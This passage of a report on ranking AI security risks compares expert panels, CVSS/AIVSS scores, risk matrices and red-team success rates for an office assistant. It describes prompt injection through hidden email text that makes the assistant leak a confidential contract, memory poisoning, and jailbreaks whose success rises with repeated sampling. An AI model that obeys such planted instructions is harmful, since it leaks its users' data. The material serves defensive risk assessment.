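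Some experts changed their answers between rounds and explained why. One raised their rating of AI users' vulnerability to privacy risks to the highest level because users keep entering sensitive data into systems they can't control. Another decided that governments, regulators and standards bodies were highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups, since only they can set binding standards. A third expert, commenting on false information, wrote "I stand by my rating" while acknowledging the lack of consensus.

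These examples show that some revisions had reasons behind them, but not how many did. To save time, the survey also filled in each person's previous answers in later rounds, so an unchanged answer may mean that the expert considered the feedback and rejected it, or that they clicked past the question.

Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on vulnerability and responsibility in advance. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to equal it (their supplement gives this second threshold as 50%). The panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the scale, because panelists who would have gone higher than "extremely vulnerable" had to choose it.

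### Two panels on attacks that use AI

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has run two panels that estimated factors similar to those in the expected-loss formula. Both considered criminals who use AI to attack ordinary companies, not attacks on AI systems, so their figures don't cover classes A, B and C. The panels are useful here mainly because they show which quantities experts find hardest to estimate.

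Murray, Papadatos and colleagues organized the March 2025 pilot as a two-hour workshop. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would successfully develop and deploy malware with the help of a language model. For each estimate, they saw the hardest task that the model could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks. The organizers told them that the chance without a model was 25%. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

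The two groups in the pilot saw the same material and followed the same steps, but Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Only seven experts answered every question, so dividing the same people differently might have produced a much smaller gap. Still, an organizer who ran a single group would not have seen any gap. A company with eight or more experts could run two separate discussions and compare the results before combining them.

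The later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered a whole ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. The organizers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts made estimates in two rounds, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. In each round, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. The process took weeks or months.

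The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step in the attack would succeed. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may simply be because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a count has no upper limit.

That explanation matters for the office assistant, where some probabilities are very small. An estimate of 25% can be at most four times too low, while an estimate of 0.2% can be up to 500 times too low. Panel Y's highest estimate was more than 26 times its lowest. Expected loss is a product, so the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates determines how much the disagreement changes the result. The team should calculate this ratio for each of its nine figures and spend most of the discussion on the largest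 ratios that could change the ranking.

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. In the December study, Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each person's ranges followed their distance from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore gave ranges whose width had little to do with how unusual their answers were. The correlation does not measure calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

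One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline the organizers had supplied for attacks without AI. Taken literally, this means that access to AI makes the criminals less effective. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. Either answer could be a considered view, such as a belief that the baseline was wrong, or an oversight. A facilitator can flag such answers automatically and ask about them before the discussion.

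Lorenz and Fritz report that, on their measure, the spread among this panel's experts fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. There is no record of real attacks to show whether the second round was more accurate.

### Panels of language models

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios in December, but their panel of nine experts estimated only one of them, over two rounds. For the others, they used a language model that played five security experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario that both panels estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the factors are combined, and in some cases the human estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

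Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy if the experts may be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested panels of language models on questions with known answers. They took published results from three sets of cyber security tasks that developers use to measure how often AI agents succeed. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other results and from descriptions of the agents and tasks.

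Estimates from the two frontier models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Across the models and task sets, their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. The researchers had not asked for a particular confidence level, so there is no exact target for this rate, but a team that treated these as 90% ranges would be seriously overconfident.

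Predicting a benchmark result is also far easier than predicting a new attack. The panels knew how similar agents had done on the same tasks, and most of their success came from recognizing the agents' names. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one set of tasks and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. On the third set, much of the high correlation came from knowing that some kinds of task are easier than others. Within each kind, the correlation was 0.71 even with full information.

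The test supports using language models to fill gaps in a set of comparable measurements, such as the success rate of a known attack on a new version of the assistant. A team facing a new attack class has no such set. It also needs to know how often attackers will try the attack. The test provides almost no evidence about that, because benchmarks contain no attackers who choose between phishing an employee and poisoning an assistant's memory. Newer models may reason better than the two in the test, but they would still lack comparable measurements.

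On one task set, the panel's largest errors occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. The same pattern appeared when Lorenz and Fritz had models repeat three studies originally done with human experts, including one on melting ice sheets. The models' estimates were close to the human medians near known baselines but differed more in more distant extrapolations and in estimates of counts. Both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 mm to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts estimated 120 mm.

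Five simulated experts also provide much less independent information than five people. In the repeat of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between models, because the final spread is too small.

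Language models may be most useful for rehearsing a human panel. In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, the average over all victims. The same misreading could explain why one human expert gave a figure three times below a baseline, but this is a guess. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. If they had found the ambiguity only after a human panel had finished, they would have had to call nine experts back.

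## Scoring attack classes with CVSS and similar formulas

A severity score is calculated from an analyst's ratings of a weakness using a fixed formula. An analyst can therefore produce a score in minutes without convening a panel, and two analysts who give the same ratings get the same score. Companies already use these scores to decide which flaws in ordinary software to fix first, so a security team may want to rank the office assistant's attack classes the same way.

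### What CVSS rates

The best-known scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. In version 4, an analyst rates eleven properties of a single weakness. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five that describe what an attacker needs and six that describe the harm.

Take one weakness from class A. An outsider emails white text to an employee, who asks the assistant to summarize the message. The assistant follows the hidden text and sends the outsider a confidential contract. An analyst who treats the employee's mailbox and files as part of the assistant could rate the weakness like this:

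| Property | Possible ratings | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network | The email arrives over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | High | The text has to get past a filter |
| Attack requirements | None, present | None | The attack needs no unusual configuration |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | None | The sender needs no account at the company |
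| User interaction | None, passive, active | Active | The employee asks for a summary |
| Confidentiality of the assistant | None, low, high | High | It can read confidential files |
| Integrity of the assistant | None, low, high | High | It can also change files and calendar entries |
| Availability of the assistant | None, low, high | None | It keeps running |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems | None, low, high for each | None for all three | The attack goes no further |

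The score is 7.4 out of 10, which OWASP also gives for the same combination of ratings in an example about impersonation. Scores below 4.0 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. If the assistant could reach only unimportant files, the analyst would change the confidentiality and integrity ratings to low, and the score would drop to 2.1.

The eleven ratings allow 104,976 combinations, and each needs a score. Version 3 used an equation that assigned a numerical weight to each rating. NIST (2022) examined whether this equation matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, because some of its features were unintuitive and the specification did not justify them. Even a perfect match with expert opinion would not show that weaknesses with higher scores cause larger losses.

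For version 4, FIRST started from expert comparisons. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the developers grouped about 15 million combinations of ratings, including optional ones, into 270 sets. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the developers used the answers to rank the sets from least to most severe. An analyst doesn't need to repeat these comparisons. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, the ratings determine six intermediate values, which together identify an entry in a lookup table.

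The optional ratings cover current threats and the company's own circumstances. If an analyst leaves them out, the calculation assumes their most severe values, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Most published scores are base scores, which omit the optional ratings. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity that isn't specific to any system, and strongly recommends adding the optional ratings.

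FIRST's user guide also states that the base score measures severity, not risk. The class A weakness would score 7.4 whether attackers sent the company five or 5,000 emails with hidden instructions a year. The expected-loss formula would give $4,000 for five emails and $4 million for 5,000.

A CVSS score also applies to a single weakness, whereas an attack class may contain dozens. Hidden text could reach the assistant through an email, a web page or a comment in a shared document, and each route might have a different score. CVSS has no rule for combining these scores into one for class A. The highest score would describe the worst route, even if attackers never used it, and the average would fall if the team found additional minor flaws.

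### AIVSS, a formula for AI agents

CVSS does not ask whether the flawed system can act on its own. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds this by starting from a CVSS version 4 score and raising it according to what the agent can do. Its project leader announced version 0.8 in Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, on 19 March. The calculation has two steps:

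uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

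Each agent factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Here are plausible values for the office assistant:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 1 | It sends mail without asking |
| Power of its tools | 0.5 | It can write as well as read, but only in office software |
| Control by natural language | 1 | Plain requests lead directly to actions |
| Use of its surroundings | 0.5 | It draws on a limited set of mail and documents |
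| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its actions vary within limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not all its reasons |
| Lasting memory | 1 | It keeps notes between sessions |
| Changing identity | 0.5 | It borrows some of the employee's permissions |
| Work with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own code or settings |

The factors add up to 5.5. With a published demonstration and no effective defences, the uplift is

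(10 − 7.4) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.39

and the AIVSS score is 7.4 + 1.39, or 8.8 after rounding.

For classes B and C, the team can borrow the CVSS scores from OWASP's examples of a compromised software library (9.3) and a poisoned database that an agent uses as memory (5.8). With the same agent factors, the AIVSS scores are 9.7 for B and 8.0 for C. The scores rank the classes B, A, C, which happens to match their order by expected loss. But if attackers tried class B once in ten years instead of once in two, its expected loss would fall from $60,000 to $12,000, the lowest of the three, while its score would still be 9.7.

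The uplift did not help to rank the classes either. When the agent factors and multipliers are the same for every weakness, the formula becomes

AIVSS score = 5.34 + 0.47 × CVSS score

This always preserves the CVSS order, but it shrinks the differences by more than half. Classes B and C are 3.5 points apart on CVSS but only about 1.6 on AIVSS. Even a trivial flaw in this assistant would score above 5, a medium rating, if someone had published a demonstration and the company had no defence.

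OWASP says the uplift can change the ranking considerably. This is true when comparing different agents, or when the factor scores vary between weaknesses in the same agent. OWASP's instructions are somewhat unclear about whether scores should vary within one agent. They define the factors as capabilities of the system, but the worked examples often score a factor 0 because it plays no part in the attack. In the library example, natural-language control scores 0, although the agent might well take instructions in plain English. Two analysts could interpret the instructions differently and get different rankings.

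### Where the AIVSS weights come from

The formula gives its ten factors equal weight, although OWASP's own guidance lists different factors as most important for different risks. For manipulation of an agent's goals, these are natural language, autonomy, unpredictability and use of context. A point for working with other agents still raises the score as much as a point for autonomy.

The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, comes from agreement among the framework's designers. OWASP calls it provisional and plans to calibrate it once organizations report how well their defences work. No defence can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, which is a reasonable basis for having a minimum but doesn't explain why the best defence should lower the score by exactly a third. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the class A attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected annual loss falls from $40,000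 to $4,000, while the AIVSS score falls from 8.8 to no lower than 5.9. A second filter that stopped 90% of the remaining attacks would save another $3,600 a year but couldn't bring the score below 5.9.

OWASP warns that the scores give only an order. A step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10, so analysts shouldn't average scores and should treat all scores within a severity band as equal. This warning weakens the case for the formula, which adds and multiplies the CVSS score as if its steps were equal. Treating scores within a band as equal also leaves few distinctions to rank by, since seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are critical and the other three are high.

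The lowest of the ten scores, 7.1, is for an attack that uses prompt injection to gradually shift an assistant's goals, even though prompt injection is listed first in OWASP's top ten for language-model applications. The score is low because the assistant in the example only gives inaccurate answers. Another example, in which an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can write and run code, scores 9.9. Each score applies to one scenario, not to prompt injection as a class.

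Version 0.8 followed a review of more than 1,000 public comments on the previous version. Comments can make definitions clearer, but incident records are still too sparse to test the weights. That would require scoring many weaknesses in advance, then checking which ones attackers later used and how much damage resulted.

### Four schemes applied to 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether older schemes can tell attacks on language models apart. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types, mostly from research papers, and scored all 56 with CVSS version 3 and three other schemes:

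- DREAD averages five ratings out of 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- OWASP Risk Rating combines ratings of likelihood, such as the attacker's skill and motive, with ratings of impact, such as financial and reputational damage.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the weakness, and the tree leads to a recommended action instead of a number.

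Many ratings hardly varied from attack to attack. In CVSS, the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. In SSVC, 53 had a published proof of concept, and 47 received the most urgent recommendation, "immediate". Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes are inadequate for such attacks.

Their main evidence, however, is low variation within each attack type. For someone ranking types, that is no defect. If all eight kinds of data poisoning scored 9 and all eight kinds of prompt injection scored 5, there would be no variation within either type, and the scheme would separate them perfectly. The averages for each type are more relevant. These are for six of the seven types, calculated from the individual scores:

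| Attack type | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks without access to the model's internals | 7.0 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Evasion (altering an input so the model misjudges it) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Extraction of a model or its data | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 8.2 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
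| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Averages of such scores are only a rough guide, and the three scales are not comparable. The ranking of attack types also depends heavily on the scheme. Inference attacks rank first on CVSS and last on DREAD, while OWASP Risk Rating puts poisoning first and evasion last. DREAD barely separates the types, with less than half a point between the highest and lowest averages.

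The ratings are also open to question because language models produced them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged that human experts would need months or years to score every attack, so they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rate each property and averaged the answers. They reviewed the models' reasoning themselves, and when they thought a model had made a mistake, they asked it leading questions until it changed its answer.

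Some of these corrections were clearly right. For example, Llama had counted the attacker's own activity as user interaction, but CVSS counts only interaction by someone else. Other corrections may have created differences that weren't there. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings and changed them only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Perplexity AI rated the same attacks' effect on confidentiality differently under different schemes.

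To validate the method, the two researchers had the models score nine known software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. Seven of the nine sets of CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly, but only one of the nine sets of SSVC ratings did. The researchers attribute most differences to changes since the original assessments. The CVSS ratings may also have matched more often because they are widely published and the models had seen them in their training data. New attacks have no published ratings, so the success with CVSS may not carry over to them.

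### Disagreement between raters and between schemes

A fixed formula removes noise from the calculation but not from the ratings that go into it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* surveyed 196 professional CVSS users. According to the summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026), ratings differed between evaluators, and the same evaluator's ratings changed over time. Ambiguous definitions were a major cause. One of the worst was the definition of Scope, the version 3 rating for whether an attack can affect resources beyond the flawed component's own authority.

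A single disputed rating can move a weakness into another severity band. Three of the prompt injection attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored differ in at most two ratings:

| Scope | Attack complexity | CVSS version 3 score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | High |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 | Critical |
| Unchanged | High | 6.5 | Medium |

If one analyst thinks a weakness affects other systems and another doesn't, the first will rate it critical and the second high. Version 4 replaced Scope with separate ratings for harm to other systems, but raters still have to decide where the office assistant ends and another system begins. The example above treated the employee's files as part of the assistant. OWASP tells analysts to consider every system an agent can reach, so someone else could reasonably count the file server as another system and get a higher score.

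AIVSS adds ten more ratings on which analysts can disagree. If a second analyst gave the office assistant full marks for opacity and unpredictability instead of half marks, the factors would add up to 6.5. The score would rise from 8.8 to 9.0, moving the weakness into the critical band. A team can check for this by having two people rate each weakness independently and discuss any disagreements that would change its band.

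A new version of a scoring scheme can also change the scores. Hellsten and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3 of CVSS on 113 vulnerabilities and found an average difference of 1.5 points, with a maximum of 5.7. A jump in this year's score may therefore come from a new version rather than a change in the threat.

Different schemes disagree even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. It covered CVSS, SSVC and two schemes that try to predict attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The Exploitability Index is an academic tool that combines a neural network's analysis of a vulnerability's description with the product's history of exploits.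 The study did not use Microsoft's rating of the same name.

Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four schemes. When Koscinski and colleagues compared rankings, CVSS and EPSS had a weak to moderate correlation. The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and found that the schemes agreed no more often than chance would predict, but this result exaggerates the disagreement. EPSS gives most vulnerabilities a probability below 10%, whereas CVSS gives most a score above 5, so the two would rarely put a vulnerability in the same band even if they ranked every vulnerability in the same order.

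Some disagreement is also appropriate, because the schemes measure different things. A flaw can be severe without attracting any attackers. Koscinski and colleagues recommend against averaging the scores, since an average of severity and probability has no clear meaning. They suggest that a company interpret each score in light of its own circumstances, such as the importance of the affected system.

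Ties also make ranking difficult. In the same data, 178 vulnerabilities had the same CVSS score as the one ranked twentieth. A team with time for 20 repairs would have needed another way to choose among them.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many companies combine likelihood and impact in a risk matrix. They sort each into a few levels, multiply the two level numbers, and deal with the highest product first. Suppose the company uses these levels:

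| Level | Successful attacks per year | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 0.2 | Less than $50,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 to less than 1 | $50,000 to less than $500,000 |
| 3 | 1 or more | $500,000 or more |

The three attack classes then get these scores:

| Class | Likelihood level | Impact level | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden instructions | 3 | 1 | 3 | $40,000 |
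| B, compromised tool package | 1 | 2 | 2 | $60,000 |
| C, poisoned memory | 2 | 2 | 4 | $25,000 |

The matrix ranks the classes C, A, B, the reverse of their order by expected loss. It treats losses of $50,000 and $400,000 as equal because they are in the same level, but puts $40,000 and $50,000 in different levels. As a result, it ranks class C, which is at the bottom of its impact level, too high and class B, which is near the top of the same level, too low.

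The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that its ratings can be worse than random when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. The office assistant's risks follow this pattern, since class A succeeds most often but does the least harm each time, and class B is the opposite.

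Moving the boundaries or adding levels would fix this example but could reverse other pairs. A company that already has estimates of frequency and loss should multiply them directly. If the estimates are very rough, it can multiply the low ends of the ranges together, then the high ends, to see whether the order is uncertain. A matrix doesn't show that uncertainty because it gives every class a definite level.

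### Whether high scores predict attacks

Ordinary software has something that new attack classes lack, which is a record of the vulnerabilities that attackers went on to use. Researchers can therefore test a rule such as "repair everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above". Two measures describe how well a rule works:

- Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule tells the company to repair.
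- Efficiency is the share of those repairs that deal with an exploited vulnerability.

Repairing everything gives perfect coverage but very poor efficiency, and repairing only one flaw that attackers are certain to use does the reverse.

Of the 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities that Koscinski and colleagues studied, 13 were in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of at least 7, so the rule's coverage was 92%. But more than half of the 600 scored that high. A company following the rule would have fixed over 300 vulnerabilities to address 12 exploited ones, an efficiency of less than 4%.

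Choosing vulnerabilities at random would have had an efficiency of about 2%. The CVSS rule did better, but it was less than twice as efficient. With only 13 exploited cases, the true coverage of such a rule could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

EPSS had the opposite trade-off. Its three highest non-empty bands contained four vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. Repairing those four would have given 25% efficiency and 8% coverage. Of the other 12 exploited vulnerabilities, nine had an EPSS probability below 10% and three had no score yet.

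A fair comparison would adjust the EPSS threshold until it reached the same coverage as the CVSS rule, and then compare how many repairs each required. No threshold could do that in this sample, because the three vulnerabilities without a score limit the coverage of EPSS to 77%, even if the company repaired everything that had one. The test used scores from a single day in July 2024, so it can't show whether EPSS version 4, which came out in 2025, does better.

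Koscinski and colleagues also examined EPSS scores for all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in CISA's catalogue. They took the scores at the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024 and kept only those from before each vulnerability was added to the catalogue. Only 19.9% of the vulnerabilities had ever reached a probability of 50%, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The researchers conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation.

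The missing scores are a limitation, but the 50% threshold is a poor test of a forecast for rare events. Suppose EPSS gives each of 1,000 vulnerabilities a 5% probability of exploitation, and attackers exploit 50 of them. The forecasts are calibrated, yet all 50 would count as failures because none reached 50%. The test also left out vulnerabilities that attackers never exploited, so it can't measure efficiency. A company that can fix only a tenth of its vulnerabilities needs to know whether EPSS ranks the exploited ones near the top, whatever their exact probabilities.

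The results also depend on which record counts as proof of exploitation. Hellsten and colleagues report that CISA's catalogue held 984 vulnerabilities in August 2023, or about 0.5% of all those published. Of the 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, 2.2% were in the catalogue, perhaps because attackers favour widely used products or because CISA concentrates on software that federal agencies run. The catalogue may also omit a vulnerability that its vendor has not acknowledged or patched. Network sensors and decoy systems detect attacks that CISA never lists, but they may also count failed attempts.

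Like the share of breaches that involve AI, the share of flaws that attackers exploit can change while the danger stays the same, for example when researchers find more flaws. A company should therefore not use 0.5% or 2.2% as the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in a new AI system. Both figures also describe mostly ordinary software and count attacks anywhere, not attacks on one company.

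### Why EPSS cannot score a new attack class

EPSS cannot be trained without examples of real attacks. Its developers collect descriptions of known vulnerabilities, published exploit code, and signs of exploitation from sensors and decoy systems. A machine-learning model then finds which features tend to go with exploitation and updates its estimates daily.

Hidden instructions cause several problems for this method. EPSS scores only vulnerabilities in the public CVE list, and a weakness created by the company's own choice of permissions would normally not be listed there. Sensors that look for known patterns of malicious code may not detect an attack written in plain English. Even if a flaw in the assistant got a CVE entry, EPSS would score it using features learned mostly from ordinary software. Those features could be misleading, because an attacker can copy a hidden instruction without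 any programming skill.

Class B is a partial exception, because EPSS can estimate how likely attackers are to use a known flaw in one of the assistant's 25 software packages. But in class B, attackers add malicious code to a package that may have had no known flaw, so a low EPSS score for the current version is weak evidence against such an attack.

The estimate also needs converting before it can fit into an annual calculation. Hellsten and colleagues extend the 30-day probability p to a year with

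annual probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

A 1% chance of exploitation a month becomes 11.5% a year if the monthly chance stays the same, but published exploit code can raise it overnight. The yearly figure is still the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw at least once somewhere in the world. It doesn't measure how many attackers will try to exploit the flaw at this company, so the team can't use it as the number of attempts in the expected-loss formula.

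For the office assistant, the individual CVSS ratings may be more useful than the final scores. If the confidentiality rating is high, the team can ask which files the assistant can reach and how much harm a leak would do. If no privileges are required, the team's estimate of attempts should include outsiders as well as employees. High complexity suggests that many attempts will fail, but the team has to run tests to find out how many. Mansour Bahar and Wazan likewise propose that future schemes include measured success rates, and they point out that a jailbreak that often fails on the first try may succeed after several.

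## Using red-team results

Red teaming, in which testers carry out authorized attacks on a system, can measure how often an attack works, which severity formulas don't. Suppose testers send the office assistant 400 emails with hidden instructions, and eight of them cause it to forward a confidential file. The attack success rate, meaning the share of test attacks that count as successes under stated conditions, is 2%.

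The expected-loss formula needs this kind of figure, but the 2% applies only to attempts like these, by testers with this much skill, time and access. The testers sent 400 emails because the company paid them to, so the test doesn't show how many emails criminals will send. It also doesn't show what a leaked file would cost, because the testers gave the file back.

### What an attack success rate estimates

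Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on three choices:

- The success criteria define what counts as a success. For class A, this could be a confidential file leaving the company.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it, such as contracts, payroll data or deleted files.
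- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what resources they have and how many tries they get.

Two rates can be compared only if the probabilities behind them are comparable and both tests measure them validly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unfair however large the sample.

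They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests). One succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the second generated a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

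To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and generated 49 responses to each request at each of several randomness settings. For the larger model, the chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the responses became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many requests that would otherwise have failed a small chance of success, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. The rates fell only modestly when a separate program, rather than the one that judged success, picked the best response.

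In a second experiment, 160 plain requests were each sent to Llama 2 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, repeated attempts may explain much of the success credited to clever attacks. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and its rates are out of date, but repetition raises the chance of at least one success on any model that gives varied responses.

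### Errors by the judge

Every test needs a judge, a person or program that decides whether each attack succeeded. If the judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then on average

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

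The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. In one reported test, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model judged the same jailbreak, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Failures wrongly counted as successes distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate for class A is 2%, and the judge correctly counts 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 6.7%, which raises the expected loss from $40,000 to $134,000. In a test of 400 emails, the judge would report about 27 successes, only about seven of them real. That is few enough that a person should check each one by hand.

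### Comparing different kinds of attack

Attack classes are also hard to rank by success rate because each class has its own set of test tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nobody calibrates the difficulty of tasks across risk areas. One area's tasks may be much easier than another's, and the difference in success rates then reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

Some test tasks may not be harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, requests about political activities had one of the highest success rates, more than 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and found that complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

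Comparing risk areas makes sense if the tasks in each match what people attempt in practice. For the office assistant, that means choosing test goals based on what an attacker would want from this company, not from whatever list is easiest to find.

### Repeated attempts

If each class A attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

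1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

If a defence stops 98% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. If the assistant faces 50 attempts a year, the defence will therefore fail at least once in most years.

Published tests with repeated attempts show how far independence can mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for one and 15 attempts on a later benchmark. The table compares the measured rates with what independence would predict:

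| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some test situations are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy situations but add few successes in the hard ones. The single-attempt rate averages both kinds, and the formula overestimates the effect of repetition whenever it uses such an average.

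Real attempts also depend on each other in other ways. Attackers copy wording that works. They also learn from failures if they can see how the assistant responds, which could push the rate above the prediction. Defenders learn too, and may block a sender after the third suspicious email.

Dependence between attempts doesn't change the expected loss if every success costs another $40,000. It matters if the company switches the assistant off after the first success. The expected loss is then about $25,000 with 50 independent attempts, but only $800 if all 50 use the same wording and succeed or fail together. A team that plans to respond quickly therefore needs to know how similar the attempts are, as well as how often they succeed.

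### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

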